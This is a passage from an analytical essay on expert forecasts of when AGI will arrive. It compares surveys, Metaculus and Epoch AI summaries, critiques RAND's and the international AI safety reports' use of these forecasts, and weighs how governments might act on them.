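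The wording of the panel's question matters because the Riemann proof was joint work. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he had found it "working with Claude". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with the model. A question about AI solving the problem alone would be open to dispute, but "substantially assist" easily covers this case. A rule that required the prize itself would delay the answer, since the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays, and written versions of this proof run to more than 250,000 pages. There would still be more than a decade left before 2040.

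A 60% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a coin toss but not especially good. The timing is more informative, because the event happened early. If the panel's 60% is spread over the years to 2040 at a constant rate, it implies a chance of about 6% a year, or roughly 7% by November 2026. The experts probably expected AI to improve over time, which would make their probability for the first year or so even lower.

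In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2050. Under the same constant-rate assumption, the panel's forecast reaches 50% in about 2037. The conference authors surveyed were forecasting what machines could do, while the panel's question also counted help to a human mathematician. Even so, the 2050 date now looks much too late. OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, suggests that long expert guidance isn't always needed.

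This does not refute either forecast. Events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen, and a panel that answers several questions a month will see many of them. But an early success should still raise a reader's estimate of how fast AI is progressing. Suppose that, before the proof, an official thought the panel's view of the pace of AI mathematics was as likely to be right as a view of faster progress that gave a 40% chance of a proof by November 2026. After the proof, the odds in favour of faster progress are 40 to 7, or a probability of about 85%. The Navier–Stokes solution strengthens the case, though by less than an independent surprise would, because the same improvement in AI models probably led to both results.

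Armstrong and Sotala distinguished problems that steady work can solve, whose timing people predict fairly well, from problems that need a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone could even begin to estimate when it would be proved. If AGI needs such insights, forecasts of it should have much wider ranges than forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. The proof came sooner than the experts thought likely, but it could just as easily have taken another century, so the ranges should be wide in both directions.

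### From short questions to AGI

In most of the recent errors, forecasters expected too little progress. They underestimated AI performance on MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro and Cybench, as well as AI companies' revenue, and their dates for a major mathematical proof were too late. Forecasts of AGI may also be too late, but these results aren't enough to estimate by how much.

The 2016 forecasts give a reason to be wary of correcting expert timelines by simply making every date earlier. Up to early 2023 the experts had the overall pace about right, and this correction would have worsened their score. The recent run of underestimates comes largely from language, code and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. A date for AGI depends on the slowest necessary ability as much as on the fastest. For HLMI, which includes physical tasks, the slowest may well be robotics, where the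 2016 dates were too early.

The size of a correction also makes a large difference over decades. The standing panel's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, roughly 31 years after the survey. That date moves to the early 2040s if the experts' predicted waits are twice as long as they should be, but only to about 2054 if they are a tenth too long. An error in a one-year forecast of a coding benchmark is consistent with either correction, because nobody knows how progress on the benchmark translates into the ability to do whole jobs.

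People who agree about benchmark scores can disagree completely about what those scores imply for AGI timelines. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at one point expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. A large part of their disagreement is over how much benchmark scores mean, so a run of high scores could leave both forecasts unchanged. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted benchmarks related to AI research slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

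Questions about the effects of AI would better separate people who expect AGI soon from those who expect it much later. Someone who expects AGI in 2031, unlike someone who expects it in 2070, should expect large changes in employment, research and economic growth before 2031. The tournament's next batch of questions, due in 2030, includes the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the contribution of software to the US economy.

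That batch also includes a question on whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83, and both groups will have been badly wrong. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01, and the result will provide almost no evidence about which group to believe about 2050.

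## Public summaries that combine surveys, forecasting platforms and models

Most people who want to know when experts expect AGI read a web page that compares several forecasts rather than the surveys themselves, and their answer depends on which page they find. The 80,000 Hours review presents AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) points to the 2060s, and a literature review by Epoch AI gives two averages, 2045 and 2089.

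### What each summary includes

The 80,000 Hours review first appeared in March 2025 as Todd's *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* It compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance of arriving: 2026 for leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus forecasters, about 2029 for Samotsvety (a team of forecasters with an excellent record), about 2032 for published AI researchers, and 2047 for superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. It also lists each group's strengths and weaknesses. Company leaders, for example, can see unreleased systems but have reasons to exaggerate. Todd gives some weight to every group, without using a formula, and concludes that AGI before 2030 is realistic, though many experts expect it much later.

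Three of the five dates fall before 2030 partly because the review uses the 25% year. Four of the groups also have 50% years, all after 2030: 2031 for Metaculus at the end of 2024, 2043 for Samotsvety by Epoch AI's calculation, 2047 for the researchers and, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2060 for the superforecasters. A 25% chance is worth planning for, but reading the table as a list of when experts expect AGI gives dates up to 15 years too early.

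80,000 Hours has updated only part of the page. The text now has Metaculus figures for February 2026, a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and notes that both dates had moved two years later within a year. The table still has 2027, from January 2025. It also omits the researchers' forecast for occupations, which the text mentions as a 20% chance by 2079. (Grace and colleagues' averaged curve reaches 20% in 2051, so 2079 probably comes from another way of combining the answers.)

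Epoch AI's review covers ten forecasts of AGI or of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Five come from explicit models. One of these, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and evolution as guides, and when that much would become affordable. The other five are people's judgments, including those of Metaculus, Samotsvety and the 2022 AI Impacts respondents. Epoch AI's staff rated how much they trusted each forecast, and the team averaged the ratings into weights. Cotra's model was the most trusted of the models and got half the weight in that group, while the AI Impacts survey got 8% of the weight among the judgments. The weighted average reaches a 50% probability in 2089 for the models and in 2045 for the judgments.

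The 2089 date depends heavily on whose weights are used. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.42. Applying the first person's weights to the published probabilities gives a 68% chance by 2100 and a 50% date in the late 2060s. The second person's weights give a 46% chance by 2100, so the 50% date would fall in the next century. Epoch AI warns that the rule for combining the forecasts matters even more than the weights, and asks readers not to take the numbers too literally.

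For Our World in Data, Max Roser put several sources on one chart without combining them. It shows three expert surveys from 2018, 2019 and 2022, the Metaculus forecast of November 2022 (2040) and Cotra's model (2050, which she later revised to 2040). Each surveyed expert has a separate line at the year they give for a 50% chance of human-level AI, which makes the disagreement easy to see. Roser counts 1,128 people on the chart: 812 experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. The main conclusion is that more than half of the experts see a 50% chance of human-level AI before some point in the 2060s.

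A section at the end of the article gives each survey's definition and dates. It also notes that the 2016 AI Impacts respondents gave a much later date for occupations than for tasks, a difference the chart doesn't show. All the survey answers predate ChatGPT, so the chart can't reflect the thirteen-year shift that AI Impacts found in 2023.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up to forecast on the platform. People enter a probability for a yes-or-no question or a probability distribution for a date, and can change it at any time. The platform combines their forecasts into a "community prediction", which gives recent forecasts more weight and leaves out bots by default. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus describes it as a median weighted by recency.

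An example from the platform's guide shows that the community prediction can move without anyone changing their mind. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the prediction is 70%. Cedar joins with 20%, and the prediction falls to 60%, which is now the middle answer. Bailey then withdraws, which leaves 80% and 20%, and the prediction falls to 50%.

Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which has a large effect on questions with many forecasters. It numbers the standing forecasts from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. The AGI question has about 1,900 forecasters. If all their forecasts still stand, the newest 60 have about half of the total weight and the newest 200 about 90%. The resulting date is therefore much more current than a survey result, but it depends on far fewer people than the number of forecasters suggests.

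Barnett's question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to meet four conditions, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation, including images and audio, with judges trying to identify it as a machine. It must control a robot to assemble a model Ferrari from the instructions. It must also average at least 90% on exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems with its first answer.

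80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in one respect, because robotics lags behind other AI abilities and the model car condition could delay the date by years. It also considers the definition too loose, because none of the four conditions involves long projects or original science. A system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The table shows how the median has moved. The 2020 figure comes from 80,000 Hours, the 2022 figures from Our World in Data, and the 2024 figure from Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group. The rest come from copies of Metaculus pages.

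| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| March 2022 | 2058 |
| July 2022 | 2040 |
| February 2024 | 2031 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The newest forecast on Metaculus gives a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The median moved more than three years later during 2025 and has since returned to roughly where it started that year. This swing probably reflects a real change of opinion, although the weighting means it could also have come from a change in who visited the page. FutureSearch, which tracks the timelines of prominent forecasters, found that several of them, including Dario Amodei, also moved their dates later in 2025. Everyone on its list who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

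Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, and readers can easily confuse the two. The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported a median of January 2026 for the easier question. That month has passed, and the median is now September 2027.

### Different events in one average

The table below puts six sources side by side. The AI Impacts survey has two rows because it asked two questions.

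| Source | Event | Who answered | Answers collected | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 170 people from four groups | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Cotra | AI has as much impact as the Industrial Revolution | One researcher, using a model | 2020, revised 2022 | 2040 |
| 2022 tournament | Metaculus' definition of AGI | 33 superforecasters | By October 2022 | 2060 |
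| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 1,714 conference and journal authors | October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 774 conference and journal authors | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 if it happens by 2100, about 2057 overall |
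| Metaculus | One system meets the four conditions | About 1,900 forecasters | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The average of the six sources is about 2046 using the AI Impacts survey's date for tasks and the panel's overall date, or about 2057 using the survey's date for occupations instead. Neither average is a forecast of any particular event, because the rows cover different events. For instance, one is about economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and another is partly about building a model car.

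Some rows share a definition and can be compared. According to 80,000 Hours, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. Their date was 2060, while the Metaculus median that November was 2040, so most of the twenty-year difference must come from who was forecasting. The Metaculus median has since moved about ten years earlier, mainly because of the passage of time. The 69-year difference between the two AI Impacts rows comes almost entirely from the question asked. In these examples, the choice of question mattered more than the choice of forecaster or four years of AI progress.

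People can give different dates even for labels that sound alike. Convergence Analysis includes a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, whose median answers were 2025 for AGI and 2028 for human-level AI. Some forecasts don't define their label at all. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the detailed definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel, and asks how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

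### Old answers in new publications

Müller and Bostrom's paper appeared on arXiv in August 2025, so a search by date lists it with that year's research, but its survey answers date from 2012 and 2013. A reader who takes it for a new survey will think that experts in 2025 saw an even chance of HLMI within 15 years, when the respondents were looking about 27 years ahead.

The new posting date can also create a false trend. The AI Impacts preprint, which gives a date of 2047, came out in January 2024. Someone who orders the two papers by when they appeared online will see the experts' date continue to move earlier, from 2047 to 2040, although the 2040 answers are a decade older and refer to a less capable machine.

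The survey answers AI Impacts collected in October 2023 also look newer than they are, because the journal article reporting them came out two years later. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites them as "Grace et al., 2025" and describes the thirteen-year shift as a change from a survey "conducted just one year earlier". A hasty reader would place that shift between 2024 and 2025, although a footnote gives the correct years.

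Opinion on AI timelines can change a lot or very little in two years. The Metaculus median moved 18 years earlier in four months of 2022, but in October 2025 it was only about two years later than it had been in February 2024. A survey's age alone doesn't show how far opinion has moved since, which is a good reason to give the date of the answers as well as the date of publication. For the 2022 survey, Our World in Data gives the date of the answers to the day.

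### Sources that share their evidence

Several of Epoch AI's ten entries draw on one another. Cotra's model is one of the five models, and the personal forecast she derived from it is one of the five judgments. A third entry, by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, draws on several of the models in the review. Samotsvety's members were chosen partly for their success on Metaculus, which has its own entry.

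Metaculus forecasters also see what others think. The platform hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't influence the rest. But the AGI question opened in August 2020, so people who forecast on it now can see the current median first. In October 2025 the page also linked to a *Daily Mail* story headed "Scientists reveal the exact date when technology will surpass human intelligence". If such stories influence forecasters, and journalists then report the new median, the same opinion can be mistaken for new evidence. Convergence Analysis warns of such "information cascades", and therefore advises caution in interpreting the fact that most recent medians fall 10 to 40 years ahead.

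Republishing can also make one source look like several. The World Economic Forum republished the Our World in Data article in the same month, under the title *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023). This version contains no additional survey, but a researcher collecting web pages could count it separately. Details also change when summaries repeat survey results. Convergence Analysis attributes Müller and Bostrom's 2040 date to "550 expert participants", which is roughly the number they invited, but only 170 replied.

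### A reader's correction, and the case for comparing anyway

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to the public, said that human-level AI was likely to arrive in its readers' lifetime. It cited the AI Impacts survey's date of 2047 but left out 2116, the survey's date for a second version of human-level AI. One reader objected that the survey had asked about both versions, and that most people alive today will probably be dead by 2116. Another pointed the editors to Adamczewski's pooled result, which gives a combined date of 2073. The editors added 2116 and 2073 to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, alongside 2047.

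The editors kept the opening claim about the reader's lifetime. The claim holds for most readers if the date is 2047, mainly for younger ones if it is 2073, and for very few if it is 2116. The editors admitted some tension, but argued that people may expect automating occupations to take longer because of obstacles other than AI's abilities, in which case 2047 is closer to the date of human-level AI. Convergence Analysis gives 2116 less weight for a similar reason. The argument is plausible, but readers can judge it only if they see both the 2047 and 2116 dates.

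However, more detail can make a summary harder to follow. Adamczewski recommended wording that describes what the "middle half" of experts think, but one person in the same discussion had to look up the term and still could not follow the paragraph.

The best argument for public summaries is that readers will compare sources anyway. A legislator's assistant who looks for forecasts will find 2030, 2047 and 2060, and will probably settle on a date in between. The assistant will make fewer mistakes if a summary shows, next to each number, which event it refers to, who was asked and when they answered. Epoch AI says it collected forecasts so that readers could decide which they find most convincing.

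This defence works better for lists than for averages. 80,000 Hours' main conclusion, that expert opinion can neither rule out AGI before 2030 nor establish that it is coming, would still hold if any one group were removed from the table. The 2089 average might change if Epoch AI had different staff.

A list also lets readers change their minds about whom to trust. Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts with actual progress showed that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while Todd's own forecasts had been too slow. The 80,000 Hours review had described the leaders' views as easy to dismiss. Readers can now give company leaders more weight, but only if the summary has kept the groups' dates separate.

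## Expert timelines in government and think-tank reports

Governments and think tanks use expert timelines in four ways: to argue that AI deserves attention, to decide how far ahead to plan, to support a specific rule, and to show that experts disagree. The surveys are good evidence that advanced AI deserves attention and that experts disagree about when it will arrive. They can also suggest a range of years to plan for, but their estimates are too unstable to support a rule that depends on a particular year.

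### RAND's guide to the forecasts

In early 2026 Gopal Sarma and three colleagues at RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* to help readers, mainly US federal agencies, Congress and national security officials, make sense of conflicting AGI forecasts. The report reviews expert surveys, forecasting platforms, models based on computing power, and trends in test scores, and assesses how far each can be trusted. It gives no date of its own for AGI because the researchers think the evidence can't support one.

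Language models wrote most of the text. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher supplied outlines, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted summaries of the literature. The team checked the drafts, added recent publications and sent problems back to the models, often dozens of times. The drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and some passages "conflated distinct concepts". Before publication, every coauthor checked every reference. Such a check will catch an invented paper but can easily miss a definition attributed to the wrong survey.

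Sarma and colleagues' summary of the surveys is better than most. It gives both dates from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski found that most citing works that gave a date gave only the earlier one. The summary also warns that experts have no track record on AGI and that wording affects their answers. But it puts the effect of wording within a single definition at 10 to 15 years, when the effect for HLMI in 2023 was 17 years. It also repeats the finding that expert predictions of AI were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, which rested on a sorting mistake that Armstrong and Sotala have since acknowledged.

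### A reliable direction and unreliable dates

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence by how consistent and independent they are. They give "high" ratings to the growth of computing power, to investment in AI, and to the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a "medium" rating to the continued success of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Specific dates for AGI and forecasts of AI's economic impact get "low" ratings.

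The low rating for dates is easy to defend, since two similar questions in one survey produced answers 69 years apart. The high rating for direction also has some support. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, although the questions stayed the same, and the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

The surveys don't show the "consistent shift toward earlier estimates" that the appendix describes. The appendix starts with Müller and Bostrom, whose respondents gave an even chance around 2040 to 2050, then moves to AI Impacts' 2061 and finally to 2047. The dates get later before they get earlier, and the definition of what is being forecast also changes. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks from their 2016 survey had later dates in 2023. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) also moved 28 years later, then 48 years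 earlier. Nearly all the movement toward earlier dates in these surveys happened between 2022 and 2023.

The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears. Survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters and people who build models all probably reacted to the release of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Yet they call it notable that an "independent European policy assessment" reached a similar conclusion. That assessment, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele et al., 2025), concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and argued that Europe needs a preparedness plan. RAND published the report and describes it as a review of the same evidence, so it adds little to the case that the forecasts are right.

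Even a real shift towards earlier dates doesn't tell an official which way forecasts will move next, provided forecasters react properly to new evidence. If she thinks next year's experts are equally likely to give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance or a 20% chance, her own estimate today should be 30%. If she expects next year's figure to be higher than today's on average, she should raise her estimate now. Forecasts that keep moving predictably earlier suggest that forecasters react too slowly, in which case their current dates are probably too late.

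Some forecasts moved later in 2025, including the Metaculus median. Sarma and colleagues mention Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. They call this difference "of limited operational consequence". That is hard to accept, because in early 2026 the later date left about four years to prepare instead of one, and Sarma and colleagues say elsewhere that expanding unemployment insurance and retraining would take years of legislative and administrative work.

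They also state, without citing a source, that the range of estimates has narrowed. The 2023 survey does not support this, because its narrower confidence band only reflects the larger sample. An official who believed that experts were converging might prepare for fewer possibilities than the evidence justifies.

### What two wrong definitions would lead a policymaker to believe

Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions, contrary to the claim in RAND's summary that full automation of labor (FAOL) "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

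The survey has no forecast of adoption, so employers could take up the machines within a few years or over many decades without contradicting the respondents. But a labour ministry that relied on RAND's sentence would conclude that experts expect the machines in 2047 and their adoption by employers everywhere by 2116, which would seem to leave almost seventy years to help workers adjust. This conclusion sounds reasonable and fits the rest of the report, which separates the arrival of a capability from its use and its effects on society. Sarma and colleagues point out, for example, that American manufacturing took two to four decades to become more productive after it began to adopt electricity.

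The 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the question, but RAND's mistake makes it look like a finding about the economy. Even if some respondents misread the question in the same way, 2116 would be a mix of two kinds of answer, not a forecast of deployment.

The other mistake is in the chapter on methods, which applies Müller and Bostrom's older definition of HLMI to the 2023 results, although the summary defines HLMI correctly. Under the older definition, HLMI does most jobs about as well as an ordinary worker. Under the correct one, it does every task better and more cheaply than people. The first kind of machine would arrive no later than the second, and probably much sooner, so an official who used 2047 to plan for large-scale job losses could start too late.

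The wrong definition also makes the 69-year gap look less strange. Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as an example of how wording affects answers, but a reader given that definition would expect machines to master every occupation long after they can do most of them, and would see no inconsistency.

Both mistakes make disruption to jobs seem further away than the survey implies. Both also replace one concept with another, a kind of error the team found in its models' drafts, but the published text doesn't show whether a model or a person introduced them. They have little effect on RAND's main recommendations, which don't depend on either date.

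### Scenarios and triggers

Three of RAND's eight recommendations are about how to use forecasts. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to stop looking for the best date for AGI's arrival and to use forecasts to choose scenarios to plan for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues say agencies should likewise prepare for several AI futures, including some in which AGI comes soon, and concentrate on those that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate plans.

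They also advise officials to ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how likely an event would be under each policy. A minister can compare the answers to see whether a particular policy would make the event more or less likely, which a single estimate of 20% doesn't show.

Finally, agencies should decide in advance which developments will make them reconsider their assumptions. Two proposed triggers are an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues argue that if either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

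The second trigger would be hard to apply. AI could write most of the code in a laboratory while people still chose every experiment, and observers would disagree about whether half the research was automated. Most of the relevant data also belongs to the AI companies. An agency would need to specify what it will count and get access to the data before it could use the threshold.

In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and achieved top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to define in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They therefore use a trigger as a reason to hold a review. The weakness is that an agency could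 hold its review and change nothing. Naming in advance who must carry out the review, and which decisions they must reopen, would reduce that risk.

The right moment to act also depends on the policy. Security agencies should respond once an AI system shows a dangerous ability, even if nobody has released it, and should plan for the earlier plausible dates. Governments should fund research and train specialists continuously, whatever they believe about timelines. They can adjust jobs policy in response to measured changes in wages and employment.

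The advice on jobs assumes that disruption will take years, since waiting for measurements is safe only in that case. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that governments must build the capacity to respond beforehand. But a reader who mistakes the gap between 2047 and 2116 for a period of slow adoption would think there was plenty of time.

Most of RAND's recommendations would be useful under any timeline: technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and international forums. The surveys make these investments somewhat more urgent but do not help much in choosing between them. In the other five recommendations, RAND calls for better forecasting, testing and monitoring. It asks governments and philanthropists to fund more of this work and names itself among the organisations that do it. RAND therefore has an interest in these proposals,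 though they may well be sound.

### Justifying attention and choosing a planning horizon

Sarma and colleagues cite the 2023 survey in their introduction as one sign that the timing of AGI has become a serious policy concern. Legislators have used estimates of extinction risk in a similar way. The surveys are fairly well suited to this use because it doesn't require an accurate date. Even Adamczewski's pooled result, which is much later than the usual headline date, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. Full automation would be such a large change that a government would have reason to pay attention even if the true chance were half that.

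Choosing a planning horizon requires more precision. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 RAND exercises recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The survey dates are of little use here, since the averaged curves reach 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 for HLMI, and 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116 for FAOL.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using four scenarios for a single year, 2030. The scenarios come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy. The report, written by an international group of experts, is the second full edition from a project that governments started after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 countries and international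 organisations nominated members of the project's advisory panel.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Is a useful assistant for structured work on a computer, but can't reliably learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
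| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month | The steady growth in the power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, but is still mostly behind in physical work | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. A ministry can check whether a plan would work in each one, an approach much like RAND's. But the scenarios come without probabilities, so they don't show how to divide a limited budget between them.

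Bengio and colleagues also cite forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, though not a date for AGI. Experts gave AI an even chance of solving 75% of a set of hard mathematics problems by 2030. The median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. An energy department can act on a forecast of electricity demand more easily than on a date for AGI, and can check the forecast against actual consumption every year.

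A pilot study asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the AI forecasting experts were already at 20%. Officials can watch for AI reaching that level, since even the more sceptical group would then consider a sudden acceleration about twice as likely.

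Even a four-year forecast can rest on assumptions that soon go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The length of these tasks had been doubling every seven months, and at that rate would reach several hours by 2027. In May 2026 METR measured a task length of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That increase is about 2.6 doublings, which would have taken 18 months at the earlier pace, but METR published its result only three months after the report. Bengio's team had already issued two updates to the 2025 edition because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report.

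The US government has also turned to scenarios. Sarma and colleagues note that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 established a workforce research hub to produce regular analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact. The hub could replace its scenarios as new measurements arrive, whereas a plan based on one survey would have to wait for the next survey.

### Disagreement as a finding

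The international reports cite expert opinion on loss of control mainly to show that experts disagree. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when people can't easily regain it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that expert opinion can offer some guidance because there is little research on this risk, but that it "cannot replace research". In the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider loss of control implausible over the next several years, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because the consequences would be severe.

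*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes that passage and concludes from the experts' disagreement that researchers need better methods for assessing the risk. This recommendation is sensible. If experts disagree because they have little evidence, collecting more could bring them closer together. It might not if they disagree about how to interpret the evidence, as participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament seem to have done.

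In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite the AI Impacts preprint to support the claim that experts disagree, but give none of its numbers. The survey does show a split, with 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision, but it also hides how many respondents hold each view. Someone who reads only that "some" experts consider extinction plausible could easily assume they are a small minority. One sentence giving the share, the exact question and the response rate would tell the reader more.

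The same passage cites Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey that looked for the causes of the disagreement. It found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. This could be a reason to give more weight to experts who are familiar with the arguments, but it may also be that people who are already worried choose to read about safety. The AI Impacts results suggest a weaker relationship, since respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as respondents overall. Knowing the concepts of AI safety is different from having thought about AI's impacts, so both results could be correct, but a government can't use them to determine which experts to trust.

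Field also describes the AI Impacts survey inaccurately, saying that the median expert answered 2061 for when AI will exceed human performance and that "10% answered 2026". The 2061 date comes from the 2016 round and is 14 years later than the 2023 result. The 10% is a probability, not a share of experts. The combined 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2025. An official who followed the citation from the 2026 report to this paper would find an outdated date and wrongly conclude that nine in ten experts had ruled out early arrival.

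### Rules that depend on a date

None of these documents uses a survey date to justify a specific rule, such as a licence that AI developers would need from a certain year. The 2026 international report makes no specific policy recommendations, and RAND's recommendations don't depend on a date. These documents are too few to show how often legislators elsewhere have based a rule on a survey. One reason to expect this to be uncommon is that a rule can refer directly to what AI systems do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of safety policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which require stronger protections when a model shows a particular dangerous ability, whatever the year. A regulator could also limit the computing power used for training, which Sarma and colleagues consider fairly easy to administer but crude, because computing power doesn't determine what a model can do.

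A rule based on the survey dates would run into problems. Suppose a legislature wants a national retraining system ready by the time machines that can do all human work become likely enough, and the system takes ten years to build. The table shows when the legislature would have to start building it.

| Readiness required when the chance reaches | Start date using HLMI | Start date using FAOL |
|---|---|---|
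| 10% | 2017 | 2027 |
| 50% | 2037 | 2106 |

The legislature can choose between the 10% and 50% levels by deciding how much risk to accept. But the survey gives it no basis for choosing between the dates for tasks and the dates for occupations, and at the 50% level that choice moves the rule's start by 69 years. Opponents of the rule could cite the same survey to argue for delaying it until the next century.

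Testimony to Congress offers an alternative to relying on such dates. Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, testified at a Senate banking committee hearing on AI and the economy in June 2026. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) discusses workplace experiments, data on how firms use AI, and the slow spread of tractors and electric power. It also offers recommendations on scenario planning and on collecting better data. Its discussion of skills and productivity is about measured effects and does not cite a survey of AGI timelines.

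It does include an expert forecast, which turned out to be wrong. Researchers gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks and allowed them to use AI tools on some of them. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted that the tools would reduce the time per task by almost 40%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. The study used tools from early 2025 and very few people, so it is weak evidence about programming with current AI. But the experts were judging how existing tools would affect familiar work, which should be much easier than judging when machines will be able to do every job.

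## Should governments act on these probabilities?

Governments can use expert probabilities to support a measure that would be worthwhile across most of the range of expert opinion, but not to settle a decision that changes with the wording of the question or the rule for combining the answers. Some critics reject even the first use, at least for the risk of extinction. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

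### The case against using the numbers

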